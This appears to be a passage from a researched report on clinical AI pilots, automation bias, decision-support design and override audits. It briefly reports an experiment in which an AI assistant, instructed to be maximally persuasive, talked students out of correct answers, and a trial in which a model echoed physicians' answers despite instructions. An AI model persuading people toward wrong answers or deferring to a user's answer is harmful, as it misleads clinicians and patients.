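Suppose a pilot covers 300 cases and reviewers find no failures. If the system fails at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 clean cases would occur only about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. In general,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

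The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the pilot's results alone. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the hospital knew beforehand, for instance from a large retrospective test.

The table gives the bound for records of different lengths, assuming that reviewers recognise every failure. The last two columns show how often reviewers in a pilot would see no sign of a failure that occurs in one case in 1,000.

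| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if no failures | Failure goes unseen | Unseen if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 95% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 88% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% | 86% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |

A 300-case pilot would thus miss the failure about three times in four. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, reviewers need about 3,000 cases, or about 6,000 if they recognise only half the failures. Seeing it once may not be enough, because reviewers can mistake a single bad outcome for bad luck.

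If all 250 reviewed renewals in one of Doctronic's drug classes were free of failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If Nolla's first 500 patients had no failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the harm a failure could cause. The most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, so a 0.6% failure rate might be tolerable, but the same rate would be alarming for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

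The formula must count only the cases in which the failure could have happened, which may be far fewer than the number of patients. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla can advance to the next phase only if its software agrees with reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who do not qualify for the drug and need a physician immediately.

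Requiring zero misses is a weak test when few patients need a hard stop. Suppose only five of the first 100 patients need one. Software that misses a fifth of such patients would still catch all five about a third of the time. Even if the software catches all five, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the share it misses is 45%.

Kwong and colleagues' second silent trial has the same problem. They report 100% sensitivity for girls and for infants with swelling in both kidneys, with confidence intervals of 100% to 100%, and treat these results as support for the model's safety. But the data contained only six obstructed kidneys in girls and one in the infants with swelling in both. Six correct answers out of six are compatible with a true sensitivity of about 61%, and one out of one is compatible with almost any sensitivity.

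The formula also assumes that later cases resemble those in the pilot. A larger pilot does not fix this, because even three thousand prescriptions for mild acne without a failure would be very weak evidence about prescriptions for severe acne.

### Does trust really grow this way?

The arithmetic is sound, and Utah's rules explicitly select easier cases. The idea that keen staff come first is an inference, though a natural one. Published trials may also be a favourable selection. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials reported positive primary results, but that figure doesn't show how many disappointing projects went unpublished.

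Most evidence that success leads people to check less comes from non-clinicians. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One recalled examining the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In a follow-up experiment, 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They readily noticed failures that the available checks exposed, but they often missed defects that passed those checks, and felt highly confident when they did. The laboratory studies of complacency described earlier support the same conclusion.

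A stronger claim is that clinicians' early experiences with an AI count for more than later ones. To test this, researchers would have to show clinicians the same good and bad outputs in different orders. The review by Jackson and colleagues provides some indirect support, because clinicians' prior attitudes usually predicted whether they would accept an AI's advice. But almost none of the studies in that review followed clinicians over time, so it is plausible but unproven that first impressions of clinical AI last.

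They could also make staff trust the software too little. If it makes an absurd mistake in its first week, staff may keep dismissing it long after they should have started taking its outputs seriously. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees began verifying outputs again after an AI cited a nonexistent article. It is unclear how long such renewed care lasts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain how organisations come to accept danger. Her best-known case is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Earlier shuttles had returned with damaged seals in their booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to companies that let language models take consequential actions. Rehberger thinks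 these companies gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time". His essay is an argument, mainly about security, and gives no evidence about hospitals.

Another difference is that people in Vaughan's account see a warning sign and come to accept it, whereas a clean pilot may contain no warning at all. The closest parallel in Utah would be if reviewers gradually stopped minding that the AI recommended renewals without the laboratory results they wanted.

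There is no sign of that so far, and in some ways Utah is evidence against the argument. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal when the state released its five-month results, and the state said it was not rushing to reduce the AI's excessive caution. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state later added independent evaluation of its pilots.

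The state's defence of the Doctronic pilot is less reassuring. When Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That is a good defence of the first phase, but later phases are meant to remove this review. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after a hospital or state has accepted it, and the new version gets less scrutiny than the original. Her warning is a prediction about Utah, and nobody has yet shown that this has happened there.

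So each step in the argument is at least plausible, but no study described here has followed clinicians from a pilot with no observed failures through to greater trust, fewer checks and missed errors.

### Why start small anyway

A small pilot is still safer than a bold launch. If a failure strikes one case in 1,000, a 300-case pilot exposes fewer than one patient to it on average. Releasing the same system to 100,000 patients exposes about 100, perhaps before anyone recognises the pattern. A small pilot is also very good at finding common faults. If a system fails in 5% of cases and reviewers can recognise the failures, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is about one in five million. The image-format fault in Toronto would have been obvious within a day or two.

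A limited start also makes it easier to stop. A hospital that has rebuilt its staffing around a system would find withdrawal much harder. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the office or the company end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. It also requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, and the company must report any adverse outcome it learns of. It is unclear whether organisations often use such powers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire models in routine practice.

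In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on silent trials, says she would like these trials to become mandatory. The case for that seems strong, since they can find faults without exposing patients to the system's advice. But they need to be large and varied enough to support the claims that people later base on them.

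### Pilots that can find more

Deliberately including hard cases can make a small test much more informative. Suppose an AI fails in one in 50 patients with kidney disease and never in anyone else, and 5% of patients have kidney disease. The overall failure rate is one in 1,000, so a team that tests patients without selecting them needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A team that tests only patients with kidney disease needs about 150 for the same chance. It can use old records or run a silent trial, so that wrong answers don't harm patients.

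*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly recommends that, before clinicians see the output, researchers document how the system handles difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal or anatomy unlike that in the training data. In Utah, an outside team that tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, although nobody had reported a serious incident in ordinary use.

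Such tests find only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for. A hospital also can't assume that their failure rates match those in practice, because the tests overrepresent hard cases and reviewers who expect such cases may be unusually alert. It still needs to include a sample of ordinary patients.

It also needs to describe a good result carefully. Saying "The pilot found the AI to be safe" could lead people to apply the finding to everyone. A better statement would be: "In 250 renewals of blood-pressure drugs for stable adults, with a physician checking each one, we found no failures, and we can't rule out a failure rate of up to 1.2%." Doctronic's rule of counting each drug class separately is a good start, because success with one class doesn't justify ending review for another. But patients taking the same class of drug also differ, and 250 renewals might include very few people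 with failing kidneys.

Finally, an organisation should reduce checks only after meeting conditions it wrote down beforehand. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue that any reduction in human oversight must rest on "measurable improvements, not assumption". Their paper is a general proposal and does not test the idea in medicine, but the principle seems sound. Nolla's thresholds partly follow it, since everyone knows in advance what the company has to achieve.

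The thresholds could be stricter for hard stops. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5% of them, reviewers would need to see it catch 59 in a row. If there are too few such patients, the company could add simulated ones. Reviewers should also record their own decision before seeing the AI's, because agreement is weaker evidence when a physician has already seen the answer. The rules should specify what would trigger a return to full review, such as a software update or a new group of patients.

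Relaxing the checks too early slows the collection of the missing evidence. If physicians review 10% of Nolla's prescriptions, the software will have written about 30,000 by the time they have reviewed 3,000. A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 would by then have affected about 30 people.

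## What helps clinicians catch AI errors without ignoring good advice?

Telling clinicians to be more suspicious of an AI may make them catch more of its errors, but they will probably reject more of its good advice too. To judge any remedy, a hospital needs to know both effects and how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a remedy raises the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject by 20 percentage points and the share of right outputs they reject by 2 points. The extra errors caught will outnumber the extra right outputs rejected only if more than 1 in 11 of the AI's outputs are wrong.

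| AI's error rate | Extra errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Extra right outputs rejected per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 16 |
| 5% | 10 | 19 |
| 1% | 2 | 20 |

In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, this remedy looks excellent. With software that is wrong 1% of the time, clinicians reject about ten right outputs for every extra error they catch. In general, a remedy does more good than harm when

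error rate × rise in wrong advice rejected × relative harm > (1 − error rate) × rise in right advice rejected,

where relative harm is the harm of following wrong advice divided by the harm of rejecting right advice. Few studies of clinicians report both effects, and some of the most informative experiments used students or online workers.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a clinician catch an error if it gives her something to check. If software reports pneumonia but highlights the edge of the film instead of the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the finding. If a language model cites a potassium result, the clinician can look it up.

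Many explanations don't work like this. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that the explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the original, or from an estimate of which inputs mattered most. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, they argue, the original would not be a black box. An explanation can therefore look sensible even when the software reached its answer for a bad reason. They also note that an influential US defence research programme made users' trust the main aim of explainable AI. That is the wrong aim for catching errors, because an explanation that makes every output more convincing doesn't help clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones.

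In the medical studies described earlier, explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model, and misleading explanations made medical students less accurate.

An experiment with 420 undergraduates suggests that people are more likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI when it argues persuasively for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant contradicted each student on a reasoning question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who saw only a one-line message with the wrong answer, 17% adopted it, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question with the assistant for up to five minutes. The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, which a hospital would not do.

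A confidence score might help by showing clinicians which outputs need a second look. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of difficult scan, and the software shows 90% confidence. Deferring to the software will make her more accurate if it is right in 90% of such cases, but less accurate if it is right in only 70%. The score therefore has to be well calibrated to guide her properly, though good calibration may not be enough.

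Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed online workers predictions about rain or about whether a borrower would repay a loan. Calibrating the rain model cut the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies from about nine percentage points to under one. But calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closely into line with the predictions. The researchers also had to adjust the displayed probabilities for how people perceive them, since people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. On the curve they used, people treat a stated 91% roughly as they should treat 80%, so the corrected display shows about 91% when the calibrated probability is 80%.

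A hospital could hardly do the same with a patient's sepsis risk, because clinicians compare such numbers with treatment thresholds and repeat them to colleagues and families. People also reported about the same trust in the model whichever version they saw.

The earlier studies that Nizri and colleagues review had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance but did not by themselves improve people's decisions, partly because people also need to know something the model doesn't. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerating a model's confidence could make people's final answers more accurate. This makes sense if people were ignoring good advice, but it would also make the model's errors more convincing.

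### Making a judgement first

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output can't anchor on that output, but they may become attached to their first answer, as the veterinary radiologists described earlier seemed to.

Physicians were more flexible in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. Seventy US physicians took part, in sessions randomly assigned to start with either the AI's analysis or the physician's own answers. In an hour, each physician worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both.

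Physicians scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own judgement first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who judged first had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, so they still benefited from it after committing to an answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Judging first may therefore have kept physicians from using some good advice on the decisions that matter most to patients.

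The trial is weaker evidence about how physicians handle wrong advice, because the researchers didn't deliberately add errors to the AI's analysis. Among physicians who judged first, seeing the analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Without the same breakdown for the group that saw the analysis first, we can't tell whether judging first prevented any harm.

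The order also affected the AI. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, then included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3%. The model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but they sometimes influenced it. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake instead of correcting it, its agreement may make her more confident. A safer design would give the model only the case and hide its analysis until the doctor has recorded her own.

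Software that marks images can also withhold its assessment of a spot until the reader selects it. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes experiments by Drew and colleagues in which University of Utah students searched for letters in images made to resemble mammograms. When the software's marks appeared from the start, students were much less likely to find a target that the software had missed, especially when targets were rare. In a second experiment, the software showed its assessment of a spot only after the student had selected it. Its misses no longer affected performance, and students did slightly better with it than without it when targets were rare.

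This arrangement protects readers from being misled when the software fails to mark a tumour, but it gives up one of the software's main uses. If a radiologist doesn't notice a tumour, she won't select it, so she won't see the software's mark on it. A hospital could instead show all the marks after she has finished her own search, though she might then dismiss marks on places she had already judged normal.

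### Warnings about errors

The laboratory that had volunteers search mammograms with the help of red boxes later tested whether warnings could reduce reliance on the boxes. In the first of three experiments, half of the 40 volunteers read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, while the other half read that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning made no measurable difference to misses or false alarms.

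The second experiment used much stronger instructions. One group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The other read that the boxes are often incorrect, that people often fail to search properly because of them, and that they should ignore the boxes. The warning had an almost ideal result by the two tests for a remedy. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. When a box was in the right place, the two groups missed about the same share of cancers.

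But half the images contained cancer. In a third experiment, where 10% did, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce misses. Cancer is much rarer than that in screening, so a hospital should not expect a warning to prevent many missed cancers. The comparison also had no neutral group, so some of the difference may have come from encouragement making one group worse rather than the warning making the other better.

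The volunteers probably kept the benefit of correct boxes because a bright red box attracts attention even when people try to ignore it. A written diagnosis is easier to ignore, so if a hospital told doctors not to use a language model's suggestions, those who obeyed would lose all the good ones. The strong warning would also be untrue of a system that is right 99% of the time, and staff who found this out might stop believing the hospital's warnings. A more specific warning, such as one that the software often misses fractures in children, would be honest and easier to act on.

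### A traffic light from other AI models

A general warning can't show which advice is wrong, so the team behind the Pakistani trial of planted errors tested a warning that varied with the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, describes the new trial. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 as they wished. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

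The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first, an anchor, stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and was meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light and calculated by averaging the output of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

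This is among the most encouraging results so far, because the participants were physicians and the cues require little effort. The gain is about half the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The confidence interval extends down to a gain too small to matter much.

Physicians saw the two cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because a benchmark score is the same for every case and can't help a physician tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A high score might even have encouraged physicians to trust recommendations that were wrong half the time.

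The 7.6-point gain is also an average over cases with right and wrong advice. Physicians could have reached it by doing about 15 points better with wrong advice and no differently with right advice, or by doing 20 points better with wrong advice and about 5 points worse with right advice. In a hospital where 5% of recommendations are wrong, the first pattern would raise scores by 0.8 points, while the second would lower them by 3.6. A hospital would need separate results for cases with right and wrong advice to predict the effect on its own patients.

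Another problem is that the checking models may make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and doctors without a traffic light catch 20 of them, so 30 get through. Suppose also that doctors with the light catch every flagged error but accept every green recommendation. If the light flags 40 of the errors, ten get through. But if the checkers share 25 of the errors, and so mark them green, and flag 20 of the other 25, then 30 get through. That is the same number as with no light, and doctors have less reason to suspect any of them. If the checkers shared more than half of the errors and flagged the same proportion of the rest, more errors would get through than with no light.

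Using models from different families reduces the risk that they all make the same error, but it can't remove it. All the models may have been trained on the same outdated guideline. They also depend on the same patient record, so if a nurse forgot to enter a penicillin allergy, they would all lack that information. Averaging their ratings reduces the effect of one model's unusual rating but doesn't correct an error they all make.

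Planted errors are an easy test because the researchers wrote them deliberately, so there was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make the same ones. A hospital could run a harder test by collecting the main model's real errors and counting how many the traffic light marks green.

### Feedback on who was right

People might also learn when to trust an AI by finding out whether its advice was right. Jones and colleagues tested this with undergraduates, who discussed five questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the assistant always argued against the student's correct answer.

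| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Followed its wrong final advice, with feedback | Followed its wrong final advice, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant's record made no significant difference to whether students followed it, so they did not work out that one assistant was always wrong. Students learned this quickly when they received feedback, and far fewer of them followed that assistant.

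But when an assistant that had always been right gave wrong advice, 67% of the students with feedback followed it, compared with 38% of those without. Feedback seems to have taught them how good the assistant was overall, but not how to recognise a bad answer. Accurate feedback could therefore make the next rare error harder to catch for a clinician who uses a very reliable system. A pilot without errors creates the same problem. The students may also have found these questions harder to check than clinicians would find many questions in their own field.

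Clinical feedback is rarely so clear. It can arrive months later, and a patient's recovery or death may not show whether the advice was good. In the experiments with a made-up disease described earlier, doctors learned every patient's outcome immediately and still believed in meaningless labels. To learn from outcomes, clinicians probably need someone to work out which outputs were wrong and what those cases had in common. A message such as "the last five errors were all in patients with kidney disease" could help them learn when to doubt the software, while an overall accuracy figure of 99% would mainly encourage them to trust it.

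### Seeded test cases

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so airports use threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it. A hospital could similarly add an old mammogram with a known cancer to a radiologist's worklist, with a false AI label of "normal". This would give her practice and immediate feedback, and show the hospital how often its staff catch such errors. The hospital could also add AI outputs that are surprising but correct, to see whether staff reject them.

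Seeding may also make people more willing to challenge the AI, because it makes errors more common. The ideal checker in the earlier calculation, for whom a missed error and a needless challenge are equally bad, caught 10% of errors when the AI was wrong 1% of the time. Adding about 42 seeded errors for every 1,000 real outputs would raise the error rate she experiences to 5%. She would then catch about 32% of errors, but she would also challenge 0.7% of correct outputs, up from about 0.05%. Among 1,000 real outputs with ten errors, she would catch about three errors instead of one and make about six more needless challenges. That is worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers, but the 42 extra cases take time away from real patients.

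Seeding known cases into routine work is feasible in radiology. Evans and colleagues did this in a clinic to study missed cancers. Such tests also measure ordinary working behaviour, unlike a separate examination, which people know they are taking. However, a few seeded cases give only a rough estimate. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, her true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the results are better for judging a department than for ranking its staff.

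A false output seeded in live care as a test can do harm before anyone reveals it. A nurse who runs to a fake sepsis alert leaves her other patients, and a doctor might order antibiotics because of it. Seeded cases are safest when they belong to no current patient and the software reveals the test before the clinician's decision takes effect. If a draft letter contains a seeded error, for instance, the software would need to block it from being sent. Staff may also start to assume that any strange output is a test and ignore a real failure. The hospital should tell them in advance that it seeds cases, and never punish anyone for treating one as real.

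### Getting clinicians to use good advice

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians often did not act on correct advice from the first version of an AI tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which uses a language model to look for mistakes in clinicians' notes and plans. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

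The second version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, so she makes her own judgement first. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice she can choose to open. A red alert is a pop-up she must acknowledge before continuing.

The red pop-up is a forcing function, a design that blocks the next step until the user does something. Stronger versions require a written reason or a further check, such as a repeat blood pressure reading. They can slow down a hasty decision. But if a clinician has to give a reason only when she rejects the advice, accepting it becomes the easier choice, and the design may increase over-reliance.

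Penda's weak requirement achieved little by itself. The tool also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, which let Penda compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. After Penda had respected colleagues coach those clinicians and told each one how her rate compared with her peers', their rate fell substantially.

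The study covered 39,849 visits, and Penda chose at random which clinicians got the tool. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool, or about one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the records, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave.

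A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, compared patient outcomes for 52 clinical officers who had AI Consult and 51 who did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval included no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool.

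Two weeks may be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Missing such a defect might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days. But one story can't show how often this happens, and the trial's results make a large short-term benefit unlikely.

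An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about the advice to be unjustified. Refusals can't account for all of those, so the panel must also have faulted many clinicians who followed the advice only in part. This is strong evidence of under-reliance, although clinicians may have had reasons they did not write down.

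The coaching that reduced unresolved alerts in the first study could help here, since the trial added no incentives to use the tool. But the tool determines whether an alert is resolved, so a clinician can improve her rate by following wrong advice. The panel rated the advice in 42 of the 1,000 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda could reduce this danger by having experts review a sample of unresolved alerts, and by praising clinicians who rightly rejected the advice as well as those who rightly followed it.

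### Time and alert fatigue

AI Consult took little of clinicians' time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups of the trial, although a statistical test suggested that visits were slightly longer with the tool. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged cases before seeing the AI's analysis took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first, but this difference could be due to chance. Leaving out physicians who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds. A clinic doctor who spent that much extra time on each of 20 patients would lose about half an hour a day.

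Interruptions may be a bigger problem than the added time. During the first AI Consult study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues interpret as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the flagged mistakes. Even at the lower rate, a pop-up interrupts about one visit in three. If clinicians develop alert fatigue, seeing so many alerts that they start dismissing them unread, a forcing function only adds a click.

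Penda worked hard to prevent this. Early versions gave too many red alerts for missing details of a patient's history, so the team relaxed the threshold. In testing, acknowledging one alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. The team also added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear. It cut the average response time to under three seconds as well.

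These remedies all take up clinicians' limited attention, so a hospital can't apply every one to every output. It makes sense to save the demanding ones, such as a written reason or a second check, for outputs that are unusually likely to be wrong or where an error would do serious harm. To do that, the hospital has to know where its own system goes wrong.

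## What can an audit of overrides reveal?

Clinicians can be right or wrong to override an AI's advice, and right or wrong to accept it, so an audit has to count four kinds of case: right advice accepted, wrong advice accepted, wrong advice overridden and right advice overridden. Hospitals that want to know where their AI goes wrong often start with the overrides, because each one marks a case where a clinician disagreed with the software, but overrides cover only the last two kinds.

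Suppose two departments use the same AI, which is wrong in 480 of 10,000 outputs, and clinicians in each department override 1,000 outputs. The counts are invented.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 8,820 | 8,568 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 180 | 432 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 300 | 48 |
| Right advice overridden (under-reliance) | 700 | 952 |
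| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

Clinicians in department A catch 300 of the 480 errors. Those in department B have alert fatigue and catch only 48, the number they would catch by overriding at random. No one could distinguish the two departments by their override rates. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital technology and nursing, lists legitimate reasons for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a poorly timed alert.

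### What audits of medication alerts found

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts, the warnings that prescribing software shows when an order breaks a rule, for instance because the patient is allergic to the drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

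| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 12–87.5% |

(The review's text gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts, but its own table includes a study with 12%.)

A hospital can learn little about its own overrides from a range of 0% to 95% for one type of alert. Some of the spread probably arises because each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied their study's criteria consistently. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm from drugs, and the review lists an increase in such harm from inappropriate overrides in all five.

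The lowest overall figure, 29.4%, comes from Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Their audit is a good model for others. Prescribers at 36 US primary care practices overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function.

Six clinicians drafted criteria for an appropriate override and revised them until they agreed on more than 90% of a trial set of 50. The researchers then sampled 300 overrides at random, 200 from the 25 prescribers who overrode most often and 100 from other prescribers who had also received more than 20 alerts. One researcher collected the evidence from each patient's record, a physician reviewed it, and a third person settled disagreements. The reviewers did not know any prescriber's override rate. Their agreement beyond chance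 (kappa) was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

After excluding duplicates and a few unusable cases, Cho and colleagues judged 85 of 289 overrides appropriate. In many of these cases, the patient's kidney function was borderline or had dipped only briefly. Prescribers' most common reason for overriding was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but the reviewers judged only about a third of those overrides appropriate.

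An audit can also include the alerts that clinicians followed. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, classified 382 alerts in a Korean emergency department by whether each alert was relevant and how the physician responded. Physicians responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts overall, but they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones. They followed the other 13 relevant alerts, overrode 340 irrelevant ones, and responded inappropriately to eight irrelevant ones without overriding them. The reviewers could not decide about the remaining six responses.

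Park and colleagues also found that the computer log was a poor record of what physicians did. The log listed 182 of the alerts as not overridden, but in at least 155 of those cases the patient still got the original prescription, typically because the physician deleted the order and re-entered it within 48 hours. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, an earlier study of the same record system, relied on logged overrides and could not show whether they were appropriate, because the database held neither reasons nor outcomes.

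### Finding the faulty alert

Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides over six months. The team showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 experts, who could often quickly explain what was wrong. For example, one alert about suicidal thoughts went off because of diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list, instead of the reason for admission.

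Override counts were stable for eight of the 11 alerts and rose sharply for the other three. One of those three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one location. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent change to it, so checking the code alone would have missed the problem. Interviews pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

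This method takes little work because nobody has to review thousands of patients' records. But the team deliberately excluded alerts that staff had acted on, so it could not have found any that led staff to do the wrong thing.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The percentages from medication alerts don't transfer to AI, because the two fail in different ways. Almost all the alerts in the Korean sample were irrelevant, and physicians overrode 340 of those 354, so an audit of overrides alone would have covered them. But clinicians accept most of a good AI system's output, and the outputs they accept can easily include its remaining errors. In department A, an audit of overrides could never find the 180 errors, out of 480, that reached patients.

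Errors are also harder to identify. A pharmacist can compare a medication alert with the rule behind it, but no such rule exists for an AI's reading of a scan, so a reviewer has to read the scan herself, look for a later test or wait to see what happened to the patient.

What counts as an override may not be obvious. Many imaging systems don't prompt the radiologist to accept or reject a finding, and she just writes her report. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians often moved partway towards the recommended treatment. A hospital has to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

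The methods transfer to AI much better. Random sampling, written criteria and independent reviewers are as useful for AI as for medication alerts, and so is checking whether a few kinds of output cause most of the problems.

### A worked audit

Suppose department A does not know the figures in its column of the table. It picks 200 of its 1,000 overrides at random and has experts review them. They find about 60 AI errors and about 140 sound outputs. The review covers none of the 9,000 outputs that clinicians accepted, so the department cannot conclude from it that the AI is wrong 30% of the time or that clinicians reject too much good advice.

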